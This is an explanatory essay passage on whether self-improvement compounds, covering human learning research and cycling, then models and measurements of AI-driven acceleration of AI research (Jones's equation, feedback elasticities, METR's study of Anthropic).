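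If r is above 1, the equation predicts infinite ability after a finite time (100 days for r = 2), so r could not stay above 1 for long.

A learner can estimate r by timing how long it takes to double a score. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before: the same time if r = 1, twice as long if r = 0 and four times as long if r = −1. Gentner's slowest beginning typist gained about 3 words per minute each week while averaging 19 words per minute. The median student gained about 0.15 words per minute each week during the second year of classes, while averaging 41. The weekly gain fell to a twentieth while speed roughly doubled, which suggests that r is about −4. This compares two different students, who may have practised for different numbers of hours, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for r to be as high as 0.

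Ability can help with learning even when r is low. Suppose ability S speeds up learning in proportion to S^a, but the work needed for each further unit of ability grows in proportion to S^b. Then r = a − b. If a typist learns twice as fast after doubling her speed, a = 1. If each further word per minute now takes eight times as much work as it did at her original speed, b = 3 and r = −2. Clear's claim would hold only if a exceeded b by 1.

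The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure skill. A chess player who gains 50 rating points every year has r = 0 on the rating scale. The same player's odds of beating a fixed opponent, ignoring draws, grow by a third every year, so r = 1 on that scale.

### Better ways to study

Learning how to learn seems the most direct way to make self-improvement compound. Some study methods work much better than others. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students learn a short passage in four periods. Those who studied it in all four remembered 40% of it a week later. Those who studied it in the first period and tried to recall it in the other three remembered 61%.

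Discovering this method gives a student a single, lasting increase in learning speed. In the equation, it raises k but doesn't change r. Suppose someone with r = 0 finds a method halfway through the year that doubles their daily gain. They end the year at 6.5 instead of 4.7, and they continue to improve by the same doubled amount each day. To match the learner with r = 1, they would need to double k again every time their ability doubled. They are unlikely to keep doing so for long, because better methods get harder to find.

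Harry Harlow's *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949) reports the classic experiment on learning to learn. Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects and food always under the same one. On the early problems, the monkeys did little better than chance on their second try. After more than 300 problems, they chose correctly on the second try about 97% of the time. They had learned to stay with an object if it had food under it and switch if it didn't.

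The monkeys became far better at learning, but they reached a limit. The first try on each problem has to be a guess, so the best a monkey can do is get the second try right every time. The rule they learned also helps only with problems of the same kind.

### Whether knowledge speeds up learning

People who already know a subject usually do better at the end of a course on it. Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, discusses a meta-analysis by Simonsmeier and colleagues that separated how much students know at the end from how much they gain. Across 8,776 results, knowledge before learning correlated with knowledge after it at 0.53. Earlier knowledge correlated with normalised gain, the share of the remaining gap that a student closes, at −0.06.

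If all students close the same share of the gap between their score and a perfect score, those who start behind gain more points. Suppose two students begin at 20% and 60% on a test and each closes 40% of the gap. They finish at 52% and 76%, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 points to 24. Part of this narrowing comes from the test's scale, since a student who starts at 60% has less room to improve.

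The correlation also varies widely around this average from study to study, and in a new study it could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. Knowledge sometimes speeds up learning a great deal and sometimes hinders it, as when a driver who moves abroad keeps looking for traffic on the wrong side.

Earlier knowledge can also give people a higher starting point without making them learn faster. College students with weak maths do worse in introductory chemistry, and *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* tested whether they also learn it more slowly, using more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students differed greatly in what they knew at the start of a topic, but their rate of learning was nearly independent of their preparation in maths, even on topics that involved a lot of it. On this evidence, better maths gives a student a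 head start in chemistry but doesn't make further study more productive.

Reading is a more promising case, because children use it to learn almost everything else. In 1986 the psychologist Keith Stanovich proposed that good readers pull further ahead because they read more. This is called a *Matthew effect*, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more. In 2014 Pfost, Hattie and colleagues reviewed 25 years of studies on this idea and found that the gap did not generally widen or narrow. The results varied with the kind of reading test.

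Even a widening gap would be weak evidence of compounding. If one child learns two new words a day and another learns one, the first child's lead grows by 365 words a year, even though neither learns faster as their vocabulary grows (r = 0). The faster child may learn more words because they have more books at home.

### Training general mental abilities

Self-improvement could compound across skills if practising one made people better at learning the rest. This would require far transfer, such as algebra lessons that improve someone's Chinese. Researchers have tested for far transfer mostly with exercises for *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In the n-back task, for example, people watch a stream of letters and respond whenever a letter matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier.

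*Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) combines studies of computer training in healthy adults. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme's earlier meta-analysis of 87 studies. The table shows how much more the trained groups improved than the comparison groups, in standard deviations.

| | Tasks very like the trained one | Other working-memory tasks | Intelligence and related abilities |
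|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues | about 0.8 | about 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| Rodas and colleagues | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.007 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.14 puts the average trained person above 87% of untrained people. An effect of 0.18 puts them above 57%, and an effect of 0.007 above practically 50%. Rodas and colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They note that the working memory gains may have been too small to make a noticeable difference.

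In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found the same pattern in 2,375 children, who improved more on a memory test the more it resembled their training. One reason is that people learn tricks that suit a particular task. The volunteer who trained himself to remember nearly 80 digits could still remember only about six letters, because his method relied on turning digits into things like running times.

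Other kinds of training have done no better. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The training included working-memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that combine mental tasks with physical exercise. Improvements on tests unrelated to the training averaged between 0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the type of training.

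Even these small effects may not come from the training. People who expect a programme to help may try harder on the final test, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Sala and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only studies whose comparison group also did something mentally demanding, and corrected for publication bias. The average effects were then between −0.03 and 0.02.

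Results still differ between studies, and some researchers conclude that certain programmes work and others don't. Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive training*, argue that chance explains the differences. They illustrate this with 30 computer-simulated studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, each with about 40 people and all generated from the same true correlation of 0.33. The correlation was significant in 19 studies and not in the other 11. Significant results were more common in large organisations, which could suggest that size matters, even though the computer had assigned the organisations at random.

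Training studies are often even smaller. The median group in the studies that Sala and colleagues examined had about 20 people, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 per group.

This is strong evidence that a few weeks of mental exercises won't make someone better at everything. It is weaker evidence about effects that appear slowly, because Sala and colleagues used only tests given immediately after the training.

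### Gains that grow after training ends

A skill that helps with later learning would take time to show its full value. The economists Cunha and Heckman call it *dynamic complementarity* when skills from one stage make teaching more productive at the next.

In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (2024), Berger, Fehr and colleagues looked for such delayed effects among 572 first-graders in Mainz, Germany. They randomly chose 15 of 31 classes to do working-memory exercises on a computer for half an hour a day over 25 school days. The exercises replaced ordinary lessons, usually maths or German, which the other 16 classes still had. The children didn't know they were in an experiment.

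At first, the trained children did better only on working-memory tests. Six months after the training, they were also ahead in geometry and on a test of fluid intelligence. After about a year, they were also better at holding back impulsive responses. These later effects were between 0.24 and 0.38 standard deviations. After three years, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

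This is the best evidence here that an early gain can lead to others. Compounding would also produce a gap that opens after the training has ended. But better working memory might have given the children the same small advantage in every later lesson. That advantage would add up steadily, as in the example of the two children learning words, without making the next gain any larger. Three rounds of tests after the training are too few to distinguish compounding from this steady accumulation.

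The trial was much larger than most, and it compared classes within the same schools, so differences between schools can't explain the result. However, few classes were trained, and information on secondary schools was available for only 393 of the children. Because so many shorter studies have found no far transfer, the result won't be secure without a second trial of this kind.

Ordinary schooling involves much more training, and it does raise intelligence scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. Some studies compared people who differed in schooling but had earlier taken the same intelligence test. Others used laws that kept pupils in school longer, or compared children born just before and just after the school-entry cutoff. An extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 points,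 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

Schooling therefore improves something broader than the material in each lesson, or at least broad enough to raise intelligence test scores. But gaining those few points takes a whole year of teaching. Nothing in the estimate suggests that a second extra year adds more than the first, as it would if the gains compounded.

### Marginal gains in British cycling

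British Cycling is the best-known example of success through small improvements. British cyclists won two Olympic gold medals in 2004 and eight each in 2008 and 2012. James Clear credits the medals to Dave Brailsford's search for 1% improvements, including in the riders' pillows.

Small improvements to the parts of a race do not compound into a large one. If the start, each lap and the finish all take 1% less time, the whole race takes 1% less time. A 1% reduction in air resistance makes a rider only about a third of a per cent faster, because the power needed to overcome it at racing speeds rises with roughly the cube of speed. This saves about 0.8 seconds over a four-minute race.

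The table shows how much faster the riders became, using the best time at each Olympics in the men's team pursuit, a four-kilometre race between teams of four.

| Games | Best time | Team | Improvement (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3:59.71 | Germany | – |
| 2004 | 3:56.61 | Australia | 3.1 |
| 2008 | 3:53.31 | Britain | 3.3 |
| 2012 | 3:51.66 | Britain | 1.7 |
| 2016 | 3:50.27 | Britain | 1.4 |

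The best time fell by about 4% in 16 years. Even so, a small margin could decide a race. In the 2012 final, Britain beat Australia by 2.9 seconds, little more than 1% of the winning time.

British cycling also had better facilities and much more money during these years. Britain's first indoor Olympic-standard velodrome had opened in Manchester in 1994, and money from the National Lottery began to pay for full-time athletes in 1997. UK Sport, which distributes public money to Olympic sports, gave cycling about £8.6 million for the four years before the 2004 Games and about £22 million for the four years before 2008. With that much more money, the team could improve its coaching, equipment and choice of riders at the same time. There was no second British team with the same budget that didn't search for small gains, so it's impossible to tell from the medals how much that search contributed.

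Success compounded in one way, because medals helped to justify more funding, which rose to about £26 million for 2012 and £30 million for 2016. But the improvements in the team pursuit shrank as the budget grew. At the Games after 2016, Italy lowered the best time by another 8.2 seconds.

### What people report about improving themselves

Since 2009, members of LessWrong have debated whether training in reasoning makes people more successful. Most of their evidence is personal testimony, which can suggest what is possible. But people who have spent years on a method have a motive to believe it worked, and nobody knows how they would have done without it.

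In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), Scott Alexander accepted that ordinary good sense brings large benefits but doubted that formal study of techniques such as probability theory and the deliberate correction of biases adds much to it. When another LessWrong member had asked what practical benefits people had gained from these techniques, only a handful had replied. Alexander had gained clearer thinking but almost nothing practical. He guessed that the correlation between such training and success in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1. With a correlation of 0.1, the better-trained of two random people would be more successful about 53% of the time.

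Alexander's main explanation was that most people, himself included, lacked the willpower to carry out their decisions, so making better decisions would change little. He also argued that people already reason well enough about matters that affect them directly, just as a good pool player does not need calculus.

Alexander proposed that people spend a week or a month marking down every decision that took at least a few seconds of thought. For each one, they would note whether they had made it rationally, whether a formal technique had a serious chance of changing the result, and whether they had acted on their conclusion. After trying this for a few days, he found that he made fewer conscious decisions than he had thought, hardly ever used a formal technique, and often failed to follow through when he did. He described the experiment as poorly controlled.

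The first reply listed mistakes that better reasoning should prevent. People train for years for a well-paid job without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. Others decide they are bad at something and stop learning it. Avoiding one such mistake could be worth more than years of small improvements, and checking a salary takes little willpower. But these look like easy gains, which a person can make only once.

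Jacob Falkovich reported much larger benefits in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019). He credited rationality with much of the massive improvement in his finances, social life, relationships and mental health after he discovered LessWrong. Alexander replied that Falkovich would have done equally well with some other approach. Falkovich later wrote that the original discussion had neglected self-selection, and that he expected the techniques to work mainly for people who seek them out. He also mentioned friends who had funded successful start-ups or earned more than $100,000 from cryptocurrencies, but many people who had never studied reasoning also made money from cryptocurrencies then.

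In *Strategies for Personal Growth*, Raemon roughly estimates that steady practice reliably improves a person by 1% to 3% a year. Occasionally someone finds a simple change, such as treating an undiagnosed illness or moving to a job they care about, that may feel like a gain of 50% to 300% within a week. But finding such changes takes so long that they average out at perhaps 5% to 10% a year. Raemon warns that people who expect repeated 300% gains will get discouraged.

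Like Clear's 1%, these figures have no unit, and Raemon offers them as impressions. They still show how far experienced self-improvers can be from Clear's rate. The 37-fold improvement that Clear promises in a year would take about 38 years at 10% a year, 74 at the 5% that Farnam Street suggests for wisdom, and 123 at 3%.

At low rates of improvement, people could hardly notice whether their gains compound. Someone who improves by 3% of their starting level every year is 30% better after ten years, compared with 34% if each year's 3% builds on the last.

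## Diminishing returns and self-improving AI

A person can learn better ways to study but still has to use the same brain, whereas AI research can change any part of the next AI system, including the parts that do research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

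Even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements can shrink so quickly that their total stays small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to Good's argument, and adds that the process can also stall when it needs something the machines cannot supply.

People call this process *recursive self-improvement*, but they don't agree on what counts. In a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers behind the paper report that some writers use the term for any help AI gives to AI research, and others only for full automation or for growth faster than exponential. The two researchers prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate of AI capabilities rises without growth in any outside input, such as the number of researchers or computers.

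### The case from diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. Most people who predict an explosion expect machines to soon become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. A machine whose intelligence doubled every two years would need 20 years for a thousandfold gain. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

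Thorstad warns against extending such curves. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations later projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

His main reason to expect a slowdown is that ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

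A small slowdown in each cycle greatly reduces the total gain over many cycles. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10%, a hundred generations bring a gain of almost 14,000-fold. If the first gain is 10% but each later percentage gain is a twentieth smaller than the one before, the total levels off at about sevenfold.

Thorstad concedes that machines may avoid one cause of the slowdown in human research, which is that people take longer and longer to learn what others have already discovered. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problem itself and would slow any researcher, human or machine. He also expects bottlenecks, because some parts of the work will be hard to speed up. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

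He also makes a weaker argument, noting that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that whether gains look linear depends on the scale, since linear gains in chess rating are also exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

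*Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, makes a similar case based on how language models are trained in practice. Lambert thinks AI will become central to AI research and expects at least a year of rapid progress. But he predicts that the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because each round of self-improvement loses some of the benefit.

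Some of the loss occurs because the automated work is narrow. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are good at improving a single number, such as a network's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without spoiling any of them. Lambert estimates that gaining the final 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training. He also remembers that software for designing neural networks automatically caused great excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job.

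Each additional agent also tends to help less. A researcher gains a lot from moving to three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem, especially since similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Someone also has to decide which experiments get computing time, and he doubts that companies will let agents control billions of dollars' worth of equipment on their own.

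### Whether better researchers can outrun the difficulty

Progress can speed up even as problems get harder, if researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows. In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied, weighted by quality, divided by the difficulty of the next step. If the difficulty doubles and the weighted effort triples, progress becomes 50% faster.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that better designers would outpace diminishing returns. He thought a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to a next generation that was more than 10% better. His evidence was that fairly small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person invented nothing comparable.

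Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the pattern would hold through many later generations. Turing's example also concerns skill at design, and many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a newer reply by Eth and Davidson, uses data about software to argue that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Training a new model takes months, which could be a bottleneck, but Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so these steps could keep getting faster too.

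### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that makes the dispute precise:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive researchers are.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time on coordination. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5 and technology has become four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the earlier percentage rate.

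With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as long as β is above zero. Human research has kept growth steady by adding researchers.

AI could add labour in another way. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. If AI does all the research, then L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing power. Jones's equation becomes

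dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation from the discussion of self-improvement in people, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency makes the research effort 2^λ times as productive but further percentage gains 2^β times as hard. So if C stays fixed, the growth rate rises when λ > β and falls when λ < β.

The table follows three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

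| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before in the first column, and 23% more in the last. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by 1,024, take about five years with the first exponent and thirty with the last. With the first exponent, the equation also predicts infinite efficiency after 5.3 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes such a prediction literally, since some limit would stop the growth before then.

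Thorstad's fishing argument is a good reason to think β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Lambert's point about idle agents concerns λ. If extra agents eventually added nothing, λ would fall towards zero and any acceleration would end. Neither gives numbers for both exponents, and the outcome depends on which is larger.

Ord also notes that this version of the model covers cheaper AI labour but not increases in intelligence. Researchers who could also make the systems more intelligent might progress faster than the model predicts.

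### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback from data on real AI development. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research institute Epoch AI that combines results on many tests. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

- The *return to research* compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1.
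- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. This means that one more point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency.
- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when the AI systems that help with it gain a point. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one.

The first two numbers set a threshold for the third. When efficiency is 15% higher, researchers need about 15% more effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. Growth speeds up if the point gained supplies more than that extra effort. If it supplies less, growth slows unless something else makes up the difference.

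Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the third number by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

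The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and engineers' work is only part of what research needs. If engineers' work and experiments each made up half of the research effort, making engineers four times as productive might only double the effective effort, or add about 4% per point. The fourfold figure also doesn't exactly match the 16 points, because it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

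A second method also suggests a low number. According to older studies, a one-point gain is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If running AI researchers took up a fifth of a company's research spending, one more point would add only 3% to 6% to its research effort. Even at the upper figure, more than half of the spending would have to go on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company has published this share.

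But the threshold is just as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and their formula gives different thresholds depending on the estimate.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

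The tenfold estimate, from 2026, covers every stage of training. Under that estimate, the observed 9% would be enough to meet the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

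The third number also seems to be rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the benefit of the next point. In the note for METR, the two authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly describes the evidence of increasing returns in earlier work as suggestive but highly uncertain.

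A good experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could start by asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Growth spurts

Feedback that is strong enough today may later become too weak. AI will probably get good at improving some parts of AI development before others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends on its own.

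Suppose training a model involves two processes that need equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only the second. As with the worker who kept practising the same step, the savings shrink. If each round of improvement halves the computing for the second process, overall efficiency rises by 33% in the first round, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth. Efficiency can never more than double this way, but someone who measured only the first two rounds might expect it to keep rising quickly. Progress would pick up again if AI learned to improve the first process too.

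A spurt can also end because one part is close to its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick and cheap to check. Measuring whether a program runs faster takes seconds, but finding out whether a new neural network design works well at full scale can require a long, costly training run. Some algorithmic improvements may help only in larger models, so they would add little if computing power stopped growing.

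An acceleration might also stay within AI research. Systems could improve rapidly at speeding up their own training but more slowly at work that is hard to check, such as running a business. Faster training might eventually help with that work too, for instance if it led to a model that could learn new jobs from a few examples.

### Losses and delays in each cycle

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the losses that Lambert describes to a model of the feedback. He compares the benefit that reaches the next system with the increase in difficulty:

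R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, training and release, and σ (sigma) is how much harder research becomes with the same gain. For example, a better model could raise research productivity by 6%, but half of the benefit is lost because people can't check all of its ideas, leaving 3%. If research has become 4% harder, R is 3/4. An improvement then has less effect with each cycle, much as an epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person. If R is above 1, the effect grows with each cycle.

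In one of Burtsev's examples, R starts at 0.75 and rises as companies get better at using AI's contributions. It peaks at about 1.06 when capability is a fifth of the way to the limit of current methods. Rising difficulty then outweighs those gains, and R is back at 0.75 by the halfway point. A new method could raise the limit and start another such period, just as a person can leave a plateau by changing method.

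Separate companies can also form a loop together. Suppose two companies each have R = 0.7, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also raises the other's productivity enough to add 0.4, the pair has a combined R of 1.1.

Each cycle takes time, because someone has to design, train, test and release the next system before it can do any research. With R = 1.5 and six-month cycles, an improvement's effect can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year (1.5 × 1.5), however many researchers the company has.

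Ord further argues that the time per cycle determines whether growth can become infinite. In an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over making computers faster, and the first doubling takes two years. Because the AI researchers then run twice as fast, the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

If no cycle can take less than three months, the first four doublings take three years and nine months, and every later one takes three months. Speed then grows exponentially, at 16-fold a year, but never becomes infinite.

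If each cycle of self-improvement takes a fixed amount of time, a system's ability remains finite after any number of years, however large the gains per cycle. For example, an ability that squares every year grows from 2 to only 65,536 in four years. If each cycle instead took half as long as the one before, a system that gained just one unit per cycle would pass every limit in a finite time.

Ord thinks some cycles are already short, because an agent can rewrite the instructions around it in seconds. But such changes affect only a small part of an AI system and soon stop helping. Better training methods take months, and a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks it's plausible that progress will speed up until the cycles can't get much shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate, and then level off.

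Measurements of the current feedback therefore can't settle whether an explosion will follow. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against, but neither value shows how long the conditions will last. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's example applies equally to a discouraging result, because a 9% gain per point in 2026 describes only one part of the curve.

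### Measurements of AI-assisted research

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026). People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure.

The share of research work that AI does is different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 35% faster. The gain could be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%, or smaller if the work it led was easy to begin with.

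The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, which published a study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers had access to internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, they estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

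Anthropic had itself found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's interval includes values on both sides of two, so the findings are compatible.

AI has sped up progress much less than researchers say it has sped up their own work. If 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, AI by itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Part of the gap may be exaggeration, and part may be that people who write code faster still have to wait for experiments.

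Even those answers would not clearly pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. At 15% per point, a 12-fold gain corresponds to just under 18 points on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the model from early 2025, and the October model probably scored even higher.

METR's estimate also has serious weaknesses. Its index uses easily checked tasks, so it may overstate how much the models improved, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who says that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He accepts that removing the evidence makes METR's work harder to check, and writes that many of its conclusions match his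 own.

Public scores do not show such a clear change. According to Epoch AI's figures up to 1 September 2026, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures cover the best model from any company, so the trend could stay steady while one company sped up. AI could also be helping without changing the trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed as problems got harder.

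Tests on real research have also had mixed results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are too few for a general conclusion, but the outcome fits Lambert's view that AI can carry out experiments long before it can judge which results matter.

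AI's research judgement may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that AI's independent contributions could soon matter more.

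### Fast progress below the threshold

AI could transform research without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, growth slows, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 30 years. A fixed group of human researchers, with the same β and a first doubling that also takes one year, would need 344 years to achieve the same gain.

Burtsev's scenarios show a similar effect. He places artificial general intelligence 50% of the way to the capability limit of current methods, and superintelligence 80% of the way. The scenarios differ only in how much AI could help with research.

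| Scenario | Highest R | Years to the first level | Years to the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak feedback | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| Briefly self-amplifying | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| Stronger | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| Strongest | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, R stays well below 1, but the second level still arrives 22 years sooner. In the third row, R rises slightly above 1 for a short time, and most of the wait disappears. Burtsev chose the size of the feedback to illustrate the model and set the first date to roughly match surveys of experts, so the years are not forecasts.

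The condition also assumes that computing power stays fixed, but the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In Jones's equation, growing inputs can sustain progress even when λ is less than β. Suppose again that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8. If only people do research and their number doubles every year, efficiency eventually grows about 1.5-fold a year. If AI does the research and computing power doubles every year, efficiency eventually grows about 3.2-fold a year. The feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, but it increases the progress that comes from adding computing power.

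More capable AI models also bring in more revenue, and companies spend some of it on chips and data, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues find that these economic loops could make growth accelerate even when the research loop alone could not, though building data centres takes longer than changing software.

A single large speed-up might matter as much as an acceleration. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast and then gives no further help. Progress would follow the same curve, but ten years of it would arrive in each calendar year, leaving little time to test systems or write laws. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess that an explosion driven by software alone has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than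 ten.

Growth that depends on adding computers can slow when no more are added. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If computing power stopped growing in the example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, efficiency would keep rising, but each doubling would again take 23% longer than the last.
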